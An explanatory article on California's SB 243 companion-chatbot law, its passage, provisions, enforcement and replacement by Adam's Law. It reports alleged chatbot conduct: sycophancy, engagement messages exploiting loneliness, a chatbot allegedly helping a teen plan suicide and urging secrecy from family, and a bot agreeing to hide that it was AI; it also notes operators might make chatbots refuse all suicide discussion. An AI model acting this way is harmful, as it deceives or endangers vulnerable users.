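# California's SB 243: safeguards for companion chatbots, their amendment and signing

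## How SB 243 became law

SB 243 is a California law on companion chatbots, AI systems that can sustain something like a friendship or romance with a user. State Senator Steve Padilla, a Democrat from San Diego, wrote it, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on October 13, 2025. It took effect on January 1, 2026. On January 1, 2027, a second statute, Adam's Law, will take effect and replace SB 243's rules for users known to be minors (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). The rest of SB 243 will stay in place.

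### What legislators were worried about

Chatbots go back to 1966, when the MIT scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that matched patterns in what people typed and returned scripted replies. Large language models, which generate new text instead of following a script, made it possible to sell conversation itself as the product. Character.AI and Replika are two of the best-known sellers. Two former Google engineers founded Character.AI in 2021. Its users build and talk to characters, real or fictional. Users have made millions of characters, some of which imitate parents, girlfriends or therapists, according to press reports collected in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025). Replika grew out of an attempt to recreate a dead friend. Its users can choose the kind of relationship they want, and some, such as partner or spouse, cost extra.

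The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2025) put Character.AI's users at more than 20 million and their average use at about two hours a day. Some apps send inactive users messages such as "I miss you", which the committee's staff regarded as emotional manipulation when the user is lonely. Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, cites a July 2025 study by the nonprofit Common Sense Media in which 72% of American teens had tried an AI companion. In a Stanford study mentioned in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, however, 3% of young adults who used a companion chatbot credited it with temporarily stopping suicidal thoughts.

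ChatGPT is a harder case because OpenAI offers it as a general assistant. A coalition of trade groups led by TechNet wanted the bill to exclude general-purpose models, arguing that hardly anyone mistakes them for a person. The Assembly committee's staff replied that this was irrelevant. They cited a woman who fell in love with ChatGPT after instructing it to play a neglectful boyfriend, and who almost certainly knew she was talking to a chatbot. They also pointed to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree with users, and noted that OpenAI had withdrawn part of a GPT-4o update in 2025, four days after release, because the model had become too sycophantic.

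Most of this is anecdotal. The same analysis mentions a survey of 1,000 ChatGPT users in which only a small group used it as a companion. That group reported more loneliness and less contact with other people, but the survey can't show whether the chatbot made them lonely or lonely people sought it out. Still, a small share of a very large user base is a lot of people, and the bill's definition of a companion chatbot came to depend on what a system can do, regardless of what its maker calls it.

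### Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024, according to the ABA Journal's *Google and chatbot maker settle lawsuit*. For months he had been talking to a Character.AI chatbot that played Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued in federal court in Florida that October, alleging that he had held highly sexualized conversations with the chatbot, told it about his suicidal thoughts and withdrawn from the rest of his life. She also claimed that the company had used addictive design features to draw him in, and that the chatbot had encouraged him to "come home" just before he died.

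In messages that the *New York Times* published and that both the Senate and the Assembly committee reprinted, the chatbot objected when the boy mentioned suicide, but it did so in character and continued the role-play. None of those messages directed him to a hotline. SB 243 now requires a crisis referral notice when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. Such a notice would have interrupted the role-play, but it is impossible to know whether it would have made a difference.

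Garcia's account was never tested at trial, because Google and Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and several others. Nolan found no admission of liability in the filings. The Florida court then dismissed the suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the terms, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). By then Garcia had testified for SB 243 at several hearings and argued for it publicly alongside Padilla.

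Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Rancho Santa Margarita, California, died by suicide in April 2025, more than two months after Padilla introduced the bill. On August 27, after Adam's parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, Padilla wrote to every member of the Legislature about him. The letter, which the California State Senate (2025) published, follows the court filings. According to the filings, Adam first used ChatGPT for homework, the conversations became increasingly personal, and he repeatedly said he was going to kill himself. The filings allege that ChatGPT helped him plan his death and encouraged him to keep his thoughts from his family. OpenAI has denied that its product was responsible.

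Padilla quoted OpenAI's concession that ChatGPT's safeguards, such as directing people to helplines, work best in short exchanges and "can sometimes become less reliable in long interactions". This was awkward for the company because companionship consists of long interactions. Padilla used the concession to argue that SB 243 had to keep covering general-purpose models, which the trade groups were pressing to exempt. Whatever a court decides about the family's claims, the case removed the easiest reply to the bill, that such trouble happens only on role-play apps.

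### The law California already had

California had regulated bots since 2018, when the Legislature passed SB 1001. That law forbids using a bot online to mislead a person in California about its artificial identity, if the purpose is to deceive the person into buying or selling something or to influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable.

A companion app can satisfy SB 1001 without changing anything. It may tell users on the first screen that they are talking to software, and they may become dependent on it anyway. The trade coalition nevertheless cited the law as proof that Californians already had protection. In his statement on SB 243, Padilla said in general terms that technology was moving fast, that "our laws are falling behind", and that the state lacked the safeguards it needed. The Assembly committee's staff gave a more specific answer, writing that the bill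 dealt with emotional entanglement as well as deception.

Two newer statutes, the Age-Appropriate Design Code Act of 2022 and a 2024 law against "addictive feeds" on social media, were meant to protect children online. Neither dealt with what a chatbot says in conversation, and courts had enjoined both, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Companion chatbots* (2025).

### Through the two houses

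Padilla introduced SB 243 on January 30, 2025. A California bill must clear committees in each house before the full chamber votes on it, and LegiScan's *CA SB243* (2025) records every step. The Senate Judiciary Committee held the first hearing on April 8. At a press conference beforehand, Padilla said that "our children cannot be used as guinea pigs" for new products, according to Pluribus News' *Lawmakers address risks of companion chatbots*.

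The bill before the committee that day was stricter than the eventual law. It would have required operators, the companies that make the chatbots available, to curb variable rewards (rewards at unpredictable intervals, which encourage repeated use), remind every user every three hours that the chatbot was not human, and submit to regular outside audits. Pediatricians, psychiatrists and Common Sense Media supported it. The industry groups objected mainly to its scope, because the definition of a companion chatbot covered general-purpose models. They also objected to its cost and to the private right of action, which lets an injured person sue. They later told the Assembly that a glitch that delayed one three-hour reminder could expose a company to liability. They wanted a single enforcer, such as the Attorney General.

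The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected on constitutional grounds that the limits on rewards and the duty to have a suicide protocol both regulated speech based on its content. Courts apply strict scrutiny to such rules, which means the government must show that they are narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest. The foundation accepted that preventing suicide was probably a compelling interest, but it thought the protocol requirement was too vague and saw no case for restricting how adults use chatbots. The committee's staff agreed that the bill raised free-speech questions but did not say how a court would answer them.

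SB 243 cleared three Senate committees without a vote against it (12–0 in Judiciary, 8–0 in Health, 5–0 in Appropriations), and the full Senate passed it 28 to 5 on June 3. In the Assembly, one member of each committee voted against it. It passed the privacy committee 11–1 on July 8, Judiciary 9–1 a week later, and Appropriations 13–1 on August 29, two days after Padilla's letter about Adam Raine. On September 4 the Assembly amended the bill, narrowing the duties it imposed and removing the third-party audit. The Assembly passed the amended bill 59 to 1 on September 10, with 20 members not voting.

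Both houses of the Legislature must approve the same text before a bill can go to the governor. When the second house changes a bill, the house where it began must therefore vote on whether to accept the changes, a step called concurrence. On September 11 the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes to SB 243 by 33 to 3, with five more votes in favor than the stricter version had received in June.

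### The signing, and whether the law was a first

Newsom signed SB 243 on October 13 and announced it with other bills on technology and children, including ones requiring warning labels for social media and a system for passing a user's age from phones and app stores to apps. In the announcement, *Governor Newsom signs bills to further strengthen California’s leadership* (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025), he said that chatbots and social media can inspire and educate, but that "without real guardrails" they can also exploit and endanger children. He added that California could continue to lead in AI if it did so responsibly. Garcia said that a companion chatbot would now be unable to speak to a child about suicide. The law doesn't guarantee this, because it only requires an operator to maintain a protocol for preventing such content, and the protocol could fail.

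New York enacted a law on AI companions, S-3008C, earlier in 2025 than California, so the title of the announcement from Padilla's office, *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*, is not literally true. The New York law requires companion operators to make reasonable efforts to detect and address self-harm, and to tell users they are talking to AI at the start of each interaction and at least every three hours after that. Maine and Utah had also passed chatbot disclosure laws that year. The Future of Privacy Forum, which compared these statutes, describes SB 243 as the first to include protections specifically for minors. New York's three-hour notice is broader than California's because it goes to every user, not only to those the operator knows to be under 18.

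### The bill Newsom vetoed the same day

Newsom also had to decide on AB 1064, a chatbot bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan that many child-safety advocates preferred to SB 243. It had passed the Senate by 31 to 6 and won its final Assembly vote by 60 to 8. Common Sense Media sponsored the bill, and Wolffe reported in *Following teen suicides, companion chatbots will need to refer CA users* that Adam Raine's parents were among those urging the governor to sign it. AB 1064 would have prohibited operators from making a companion chatbot available to anyone under 18 unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of certain conduct, including encouraging self-harm, violence, drug use or disordered eating, engaging in sexually explicit exchanges, offering therapy without a professional's supervision, and putting validation of a child's beliefs ahead of accuracy or safety.

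The dispute was over the word "capable". SB 243 requires operators to have procedures and take reasonable measures, so an operator can comply even if a particular conversation goes badly. AB 1064 would have judged a product by what it was foreseeably capable of doing. Opponents led by the Computer & Communications Industry Association said that no general-purpose model could meet that standard. They argued that weight-loss advice that is harmless to most teenagers might encourage one with an eating disorder, and that a model could not distinguish between them. AB 1064's defenders answered that it covered only a closed list of the worst behavior. That is a fair description of the entries on self-harm and sex, but it fits the entry on validation much less well. Almost any chatbot will sometimes agree with a user when it shouldn't, so a cautious company might well have barred minors.

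Newsom sided with the opponents. In his veto message for AB 1064, reproduced in the California Legislature's *Governor's Veto* (2025), he called the interactions at issue "abhorrent" but wrote that the restrictions were so broad that they might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these tools. He argued that adolescents have to learn to deal with AI safely and cannot do that if the state keeps it from them. He also cited SB 243's suicide protocols, reports to the state and duties toward minors as evidence that California had already acted. He did not mention that the duties toward minors apply only when the operator knows the user is a minor. This was one of the main differences between the bills, since from 2027 AB 1064 would have protected every user whom the operator had not reasonably determined to be an adult.

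Bauer-Kahan was "sorely disappointed", according to a statement from her office (Office of Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan, 2025). In his veto message, Newsom promised to work with the Legislature the following year on a bill that would build on SB 243 and let young people use AI safely. Padilla wrote that bill, with Bauer-Kahan as a coauthor, and Newsom signed it on September 10, 2026. It is called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI supported it.

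## Who is covered, what every user is owed and how the law is enforced

Adam's Law leaves SB 243's duties to users of every age in place. It also reuses SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, as the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) shows, so that definition determines which products both laws cover.

### What counts as a companion chatbot

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system with a natural language interface, which people can type or talk to in ordinary words. To qualify, the system must give "adaptive, human-like responses", which excludes phone menus and bots that give everyone the same scripted answers. It must also be "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by showing humanlike features and being able to sustain a relationship over several interactions.

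Nearly every modern chatbot fits the first two elements, so most disputes will be about social needs, where the important word is "capable". Eichen and Leong conclude that a chatbot doesn't have to be designed for companionship to be covered, as long as it can recall a user's past interactions and can meet social needs when the user prompts it to. They treat memory as essential, but the word "including" could mean that sustaining a relationship is just one way of meeting a social need. If so, a chatbot that forgets everything after each session might still be covered.

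The law's duties fall on operators, whatever their size or revenue. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims notes that operators include businesses that deploy a chatbot someone else developed, so a two-person company selling a virtual girlfriend that runs on another firm's model has the same duties as Character.AI.

There are three exemptions:

- a bot "used only for" customer service, a business's operations, productivity and analysis related to source information, internal research or technical assistance;
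- a video game bot that sticks to the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or keep up a dialogue on other unrelated topics;
- a stand-alone voice assistant, such as a smart speaker, that doesn't sustain a relationship across interactions or produce output likely to elicit an emotional response.

A general assistant with memory, such as ChatGPT, is probably covered. The business exemption doesn't apply because people use it for more than productivity. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) also concludes that ChatGPT and Gemini can be companion chatbots, because many such systems write in the first person, use emotional language and can recall earlier chats. It adds that Sam Altman has advertised ChatGPT's ability to "act like a friend". That advertising would make it hard for OpenAI to argue that ChatGPT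 can't meet a social need.

A bot that only rebooks flights for an airline is exempt as customer service. Crowell & Moring's *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* gives a harder example, a virtual concierge whose owner hopes guests will like it enough to keep talking and perhaps book a longer stay. A concierge that remembers returning guests and asks about personal matters, such as a divorce, is doing more than customer service.

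An innkeeper in a fantasy game who can talk only about quests is exempt too. But if the studio connects the innkeeper to a large language model, the exemption depends on whether players can get the character to discuss their depression. To keep the exemption, the studio has to block such subjects, even if the character rarely raises them. Without the exemption, the innkeeper would count as a companion chatbot only if it met the law's definition.

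TechNet's coalition called the definition vague as well as too broad. It asked whether a model that plays the interviewer in a mock job interview meets a "social need", and whether a model that draws on earlier queries can "sustain a relationship". In response, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025) cites the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, in which social needs are needs for belonging that friends, partners and family usually satisfy. A mock interview wouldn't normally meet such a need. On memory, the staff wrote that recalling earlier conversations is how real relationships develop.

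This reply works for a tool that only runs mock interviews. It works less well for a general model, because the staff described chatbots that people design or use to fill an emotional need, while the law's definition depends on what a chatbot can do, and a model that can play an interviewer can usually play a romantic partner too. The coalition was right that the definition is broad, but the committee wanted it to be. The same argument is going on elsewhere. McQue (2026) reported in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that tech companies are trying to get some of their key products exempted as states write chatbot rules.

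### The AI notice

An operator must tell users clearly and conspicuously that a companion chatbot is artificially generated and not human, but only if a reasonable person interacting with it would be misled into thinking it was human. The operator of a well-known assistant could therefore decide that it owes no notice, even if a gullible user is misled. The law sets no schedule for repeating the notice to adults.

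The condition addresses deception better than it addresses attachment. The Assembly committee's 2025 analysis gave the example of a customer service bot from Bland AI that, in a mock call for a dermatology office, agreed to hide from a patient that she was talking to AI. SB 243 probably wouldn't apply to that bot, because the law exempts customer service bots. On attachment, the committee's 2026 analysis quotes research by Fraser and colleagues suggesting that people who know they are talking to AI still find the emotional experience meaningful.

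### The suicide and self-harm protocol

The law's heaviest duty on operators is to maintain a protocol for preventing a companion chatbot from producing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm, and they may not let the chatbot engage with users without one. The protocol must include referring users who express any of these to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line. The operator must also publish details of the protocol on its website.

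The protection this offers depends on the quality of the protocol, and the law sets hardly any standard for it. No agency has to approve the protocol. The law sets no minimum accuracy for recognizing a user in danger, and "details" could mean one paragraph. The operator doesn't have to end the conversation after sending a referral, although the Assembly committee's staff had described an earlier version of the bill as requiring "immediate interruption". A company whose software misses most suicidal messages could argue that it complies, though a court might answer that a company doesn't "maintain" a protocol it knows to be useless.

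Even if a protocol did keep chatbots from talking to children about suicide, as Megan Garcia expected, that might not be a good result, because a teenager may ask how to help a suicidal friend. The phrase "suicide content" doesn't distinguish between encouraging suicide and talking someone out of it, so a cautious operator might make its chatbot refuse the whole subject and show a phone number. Adam's Law will use narrower wording for children, aimed at statements that promote suicide or self-harm.

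The largest companies may not have had to change much. In 2025 the Assembly committee's staff wrote that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already had systems to detect suicidal ideation and routinely directed users to crisis services. According to the 2026 analysis, Character.AI has since announced a ban on users under 18 and added crisis resources, and OpenAI has announced a way to notify parents with linked accounts when its system detects that a teenager is in acute distress. Both companies announced these steps in the fall of 2025, before SB 243 took effect, and the committee attributes them to lawsuits and growing concern, so they are poor evidence that the law is working. The protocol duty probably matters more for what the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025) calls "thousands of knockoffs", which get less attention from the press and lawyers.

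### The warning about minors

Operators must also tell users that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors. The warning must appear in the app, the browser or any other format people use to reach the platform. Unlike the AI notice, it doesn't have to be "clear and conspicuous". The trade groups feared that disclosures to minors would force companies to verify ages, which is expensive and intrusive. The Assembly committee's staff replied that this warning goes to everyone, so operators don't need to know who is a child. The warning costs very little to provide, but it doesn't tell parents which minors are at risk or why.

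### The free-speech objections

The Electronic Frontier Foundation complained that the protocol was vague, partly because of the words "including, but not limited to", which are still in the law. With that wording, an operator that sends every crisis referral can't be certain it has done enough. The foundation also thought the warning was unconstitutional because it is based on the assumption that all companion chatbots are risky for minors. It argued that a chatbot is only as good or bad as its programming and training data.

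The Senate Judiciary Committee set out the tests a court might apply. A rule whose purpose is unrelated to the content of speech gets intermediate scrutiny, which means it must be narrowly tailored to a significant government interest but needn't be the least restrictive option. A rule is content based if officials have to examine a message to decide whether someone broke the rule. Courts presume content-based rules unconstitutional and apply strict scrutiny to them. They are more lenient with rules that compel commercial speech, and generally uphold those that directly advance a substantial government interest.

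The protocol looks content based, because nobody can check compliance without reading what the user and the chatbot wrote about suicide. The final wording may have strengthened the foundation's objection, because the version it criticized dealt with responding to what users said, while the enacted one also deals with preventing the chatbot from producing certain content. The warning has a better chance of being upheld if a court treats it as commercial speech, but that isn't guaranteed. According to Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*, the trade group NetChoice has asked a federal court to strike down California's mental health labels for social media, arguing that the state can't force a service to "act as a mouthpiece" for it.

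It is also unsettled whether a chatbot's output is speech. In May 2025 the judge in Garcia's case refused to dismiss it on free-speech grounds. Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025) quotes her as saying that the companies "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM" are speech. This was an early ruling by a Florida trial court, and the case settled before an appeals court could review it.

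The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection leaned toward the same view in 2026. Its staff cited the law professor Cass Sunstein, who compared the First Amendment rights of AI to those of a toaster, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who suggested in a 2024 case that constitutional protection may weaken as technology separates the output from any human's choice. On the other side, the staff noted that Sunstein accepts that restricting AI can violate the rights of human beings, and that Volokh and colleagues argue that people who carefully shape a model to reflect their own views may be speaking through it.

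Even if California wins that argument, the objections to the crisis referral and the warning will remain. The state requires companies to deliver those messages, so whether the chatbot has rights makes little difference. SB 243 has a severability clause, so if a court struck down one provision, the rest of the law would survive.

### The yearly report

From July 1, 2027, operators must report every year to the Office of Suicide Prevention, which is part of California's Department of Public Health. A report has three items:

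- the number of crisis referrals the operator issued in the preceding calendar year;
- its protocols for detecting, removing and responding to suicidal ideation by users;
- its protocols for prohibiting the chatbot from responding about suicidal ideation or actions.

The office must post data from the reports on its website. On a plain reading, the first report will cover 2026, so operators should have been counting referrals since the law took effect.

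The count will be easy to misread because it covers notices, and one person may receive 20 in a week. An app can also report a lower number because it recognizes fewer users at risk. If two apps each have 1,000 users who express suicidal thoughts during a year, and one recognizes 900 of them and sends each a referral while the other recognizes 100, the second will report the lower number and look safer. Neither number shows whether anyone contacted a hotline or got better.

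An operator can't use the report to explain its figure either, because the report may contain only the three listed items and no identifiers or personal information. This protects users' privacy, but it also excludes the total number of users, which is needed to compare a large app with a small one.

The law also requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but the report doesn't have to include such a measurement. The requirement would make more sense alongside the count of detected ideation that earlier versions of the bill required. It may still affect how operators decide who gets a referral. Companies can produce estimates of this general kind. The Assembly committee's 2026 analysis cites OpenAI data suggesting that about 560,000 of its weekly users may show signs of emergencies related to psychosis or mania.

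The ban on personal information applies to the report, not to an operator's logs. Daily Journal's *California's companion-chatbot law may be creating discoverable records in family law cases* (2026) suggests that those logs could end up in court. For instance, a parent fighting for custody might ask for the other parent's chatbot records.

### Suing an operator

National Law Review's *When AI Feels Human* (2026) notes that earlier bot disclosure laws had no private right of action. Under SB 243, a person can sue if a violation causes them "injury in fact", meaning a real and concrete harm. Someone who merely notices that a warning is missing probably has no case. A successful plaintiff can get an injunction, reasonable attorney's fees and costs, and either actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

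A user harmed by a violation can recover actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is larger. Suppose a court finds that an operator violated the law twice and that this harmed a user. The minimum award is $2,000, so a user with $1,200 in actual damages would receive $2,000. If the actual damages were $30,000, the user would receive $30,000.

The California Legislature didn't say how to count violations. If an operator runs for 100 days without a protocol and a user has 40 conversations in that time, a court could find one violation, 40 or 100, making the minimum damages $1,000, $40,000 or $100,000. The count matters most when many people with small losses sue together. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the right to sue has drawn attention because claims could be large, and Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting*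 (2025) advised operators to comply promptly for that reason. Each plaintiff must still prove an injury, which should keep many of these claims out of court.

In a case about a death, the $1,000 minimum hardly matters. The family would have to show that a violation of SB 243, such as a missing protocol, led to the death, which is difficult. Showing that the chatbot behaved terribly wouldn't be enough under this law, although it might be under others.

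TechNet's coalition argued that enforcement by the Attorney General alone would be more consistent and would let companies ask the regulator for guidance and learn from earlier judgments. It said private suits are prone to abuse and encourage settlements that the public never sees. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed this argument without answering it. Garcia's case, which ended in a settlement, gives the argument some support. The coalition's example of a glitch that delays one reminder is weaker, because the delay would have to injure someone before anyone could sue.

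The best argument for private suits is that an injured family doesn't have to wait for a busy public office to take up its case, and that the money goes to the family. The fee provision also makes it easier for people with small losses to find a lawyer. If the Assembly committee is right that companies added safeguards partly in response to lawsuits, then suits, including those that settled, have already done some good.

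But relying on injured people to sue leaves a gap in enforcement. If an operator never files its yearly report, it is hard to see who was injured, and SB 243 gives the Office of Suicide Prevention no power to fine anyone. SB 243 doesn't name a public enforcer, though prosecutors might be able to use California's general law against unfair business practices. Adam's Law will let both prosecutors and injured children sue over violations of its own rules.

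### Lawsuits in 2026

No court appears to have ruled on SB 243 yet. In January 2026, when the law had been in effect for about two weeks, Padilla proposed to strengthen it with another bill, SB 300. The trade groups objected that nobody had had a chance to see how the original worked in practice, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026).

People have continued to sue chatbot companies. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) blames a woman's suicide on OpenAI's design decisions, alleging that the company built GPT-4o to flatter users, imitate human feeling and keep them engaged. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT encouraged a man on the day he attempted suicide. In August the law firm Gibbs Mura (2026) announced a suit alleging that Character.AI's chatbots can cause or contribute to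 addiction, depression and self-harm in children and teenagers.

Claims like these don't depend on SB 243. The law adds to an operator's other legal duties, so a company can't defeat a negligence or product liability claim simply by showing that it had a protocol. A plaintiff can't use SB 243 against conduct from before January 1, 2026, when its duties began. For later injuries, the published protocol may be useful evidence, because a plaintiff can compare what the operator said its chatbot would do with what the chatbot did.

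## Protections for known minors, and what replaces them

SB 243 gives extra protection to known minors, meaning users the operator knows are under 18. Section 22602(c) of California's Business and Professions Code sets out the operator's duties toward them. Adam's Law deletes that section on January 1, 2027, one year after the section took effect.

### The three duties

The operator must tell every known minor that they are interacting with AI. Other users get this notice only if a reasonable person would be misled.

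By default, the operator must also show a known minor a clear and conspicuous notification at least every three hours during "continuing" interactions. The notification must remind the minor to take a break and say that the chatbot is not human.

Finally, SB 243 requires the operator to take "reasonable measures" to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or video or "directly stating" that the minor should engage in sexually explicit conduct.

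This last duty covers pictures and video, but it covers text only when the chatbot directly tells the minor to do something sexual. So it doesn't stop a chatbot from writing a detailed sex scene with a 15-year-old. That is a strange omission, since Megan Garcia's lawsuit was about sexualized conversations. The operator also owes only "reasonable measures", so it hasn't necessarily broken the law if its filter fails.

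The reminder is also weak. The words "by default" suggest that someone can switch it off, and the law doesn't require that person to be a parent. The three-hour interval is long, too. Character.AI's users average about two hours a day, so an average day's use wouldn't trigger a reminder even if it were all in one sitting.

### A seven-hour session

Suppose a 15-year-old chats on a companion app from 1 p.m. to 8 p.m. If the operator knows the user's age, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI and show a reminder by 4 p.m. and another by 7 p.m. The teenager can dismiss both reminders and keep chatting. If the teenager takes a break from 3:30 to 4, the operator could argue that a new interaction began at 4, so a single reminder at 7 is enough.

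If the operator doesn't know the user's age, it doesn't have to send any reminders in those seven hours. It has to disclose that the chatbot is AI only if a reasonable person would be misled, and SB 243 doesn't require it to take measures against sexual images. The suicide and self-harm protocol and the general warning about minors still apply.

### What it means to know, and what it costs to find out

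SB 243 doesn't define "knows". If a user types that she is in ninth grade, the company has that sentence on its servers, but perhaps no employee has read it. Lawyers distinguish actual knowledge from constructive knowledge, which is what a company should have realized from the information it had. The word "knows" on its own suggests actual knowledge. This gives a company a reason not to ask about age, because it owes less to children it hasn't identified.

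Age checks are the obvious remedy, but operators would have to check adults as well as children. On a companion app, that could mean linking a face scan or a passport to conversations about loneliness, sex or suicide. The best argument for the knowledge condition is that it avoids this.

AB 1043, the Digital Age Assurance Act, offers a less intrusive way to learn a user's age. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) listed it among the bills signed with SB 243. Operating systems will ask for a user's age at account setup and send apps a signal that gives only the user's age bracket (under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult). According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300* (2026), the law treats a developer that receives the signal as having actual knowledge of the user's age range, even if the developer willfully disregards it.

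The signal is only as accurate as what somebody entered when setting up the device. It also reaches apps but not websites, as the Free Speech Coalition, an adult-industry trade group, points out in *California's Device-Based Age-Verification Bill Does Not Apply to Adult Sites*. Still, the signal would have made it much harder for an app to claim under SB 243 that it didn't know a user was a minor. But AB 1043 takes effect on January 1, 2027, the same day SB 243's duties toward known minors end.

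### Do reminders and disclosures work?

The evidence before legislators was indirect. In its 2026 analysis of Adam's Law, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the research by Fraser and colleagues on users' emotional responses. It also quoted a 2025 report in which Minnesota's attorney general argues that chatbots' design makes them seem misleadingly human "despite in-product reminders that chatbots are not real". The analysis cited no experiment on break reminders.

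Both passages suggest that disclosure does little to prevent attachment. But neither compares people who saw a reminder with people who didn't, so they can't show whether a reminder shortens a session. TechNet was right to complain in 2026 that SB 243 had "no empirical record". The law's yearly reports won't supply the missing evidence, because they don't cover reminders or hours of use.

### Padilla's first repair

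Padilla tried to strengthen section 22602(c) almost as soon as it took effect. On January 5, 2026, he replaced the contents of SB 300, a stalled bill on public officials' conflicts of interest, with amendments to SB 243. The amendments would have deleted the word "visual" and the phrase "institute reasonable measures" from the section, requiring operators to prevent their chatbots from producing, or "facilitating the exchange of", sexually explicit material in any form, including text.

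The text of SB 300, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 300* (2026), applies the bill's duties when an operator has "actual knowledge" that a user is a minor. The official digest instead says "constructive knowledge", and the California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics praised the bill for that standard. The text is what would have become law, so operators wouldn't have been responsible for children they merely should have recognized. But because its wording matched AB 1043's, operators would have found it difficult to ignore an age signal.

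TechNet and two other business groups argued that a duty to prevent sexual material, combined with private lawsuits, amounted to strict liability, which applies however careful a company has been. The Assembly committee's staff replied that if the companies really faced so much risk, this raised "significant questions about the safety of these products for minors". That is a good reply to a company with poor safeguards, but it is less convincing against one whose filter very occasionally fails, because SB 300 would have treated that company like one with no filter.

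The Senate passed SB 300 38 to 0 on January 26, 2026, and two Assembly committees approved it. On August 30, at Assemblymember Aguiar-Curry's request, the Assembly moved it to the inactive file, which holds bills that aren't going forward. The next day the Legislature passed Adam's Law, which deletes the section that SB 300 would have amended. That probably explains the move, although SB 300's official history doesn't include a reason.

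### From a ballot measure to Adam's Law

Early in 2026, Common Sense Media, which had sponsored the vetoed AB 1064, joined OpenAI in proposing a ballot measure on chatbots and children. A coalition of child-safety and civil society groups objected in an open letter titled "Oppose OpenAI Writing Its Own Regulations in California". The advocacy group Children Now said the measure had "numerous loopholes". Common Sense Media and OpenAI then halted the effort so that the Legislature could take up the issue.

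Padilla's SB 1119 and a parallel bill by Assemblymembers Buffy Wicks and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan both built on the measure's framework. In August the three lawmakers united behind SB 1119. The Assembly passed it 69 to 4, and the Senate gave final approval 39 to 0, according to CalMatters (2026).

So OpenAI, which Adam Raine's parents are suing, helped shape the starting point of the law named after their son. But TechNet and other trade groups opposed the law to the end, so OpenAI's role doesn't make it a favor to the industry. *A Victory for Children*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla, quotes Raine's parents calling the law "a serious and much needed step forward".

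### Determine age or protect everyone

Under Adam's Law, an operator must either determine each user's age or apply the protections for children to everyone, so it can no longer avoid those protections by not knowing a user's age.

An operator that determines ages must use the AB 1043 signal where it can. If the signal can't establish a user's age, as on a website, the operator must follow the standard in California's 2024 social media law. Eichen and Leong report that the Attorney General's proposed regulations under that law would allow facial age estimation, government identification, and cryptographic methods that reveal only whether someone is a minor, but not a user's own statement of age.

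An operator that applies the limits meant for children to every user can avoid age checks, but only for adults who accept those limits. It can't lift the limits for a user until it has actual knowledge that the user isn't a child, so an adult who wants to chat for a third hour may have to prove their age.

An operator can also bar children. It must then determine users' ages and publish how it does so, but it is exempt from most of the other duties. For a small company this may well be the cheapest option, so Adam's Law could lead to some children being excluded, as Newsom feared AB 1064 would.

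### Time limits and other defaults

The chaptered text in GovBuddy sets these defaults for children:

- one hour in a single continuous session;
- two hours a day in total, across all the operator's companion chatbots;
- no push notifications;
- no persistent memory, which means using past conversations in future ones, though the rules are somewhat looser from age 16.

Only a parent can change these settings. If no parent account is linked to the child's, they stay as they are.

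Under these rules, the 15-year-old who starts at 1 p.m. has to stop at 2 p.m. The teenager can return after a break, whose length the law doesn't specify, but has only one hour left that day. This is much stronger than two notices that anyone can dismiss, but it is easy to get around, because the teenager can open another company's app and get another two hours.

TechNet objected that the limits would also apply to a 17-year-old using a general assistant for schoolwork. They will apply if the assistant meets the definition of a companion chatbot, as ChatGPT probably does. A parent can extend the time, but a student whose parents never link an account can't get an extension.

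### Crisis steps

Operators that admit children must have a protocol to reduce any material risk that the chatbot will promote suicide or self-harm to them. The protocol must include referrals to crisis services. If the operator determines that there is a "credible and imminent threat" that a child will attempt suicide or self-harm, it must take at least one further step. It can notify a linked parent, unless that would risk serious harm to the child, or give the child a direct way to reach the 988 crisis line or an equivalent.

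An operator can therefore refer a child to a crisis line without telling the parent at that point. The June version of the bill would have required notice to linked parents within 12 hours, by default, when a child faced a substantial risk of harm. The final version protects teenagers who would stop confiding in a chatbot if it might alert their parents, but it also means some parents will find out too late.

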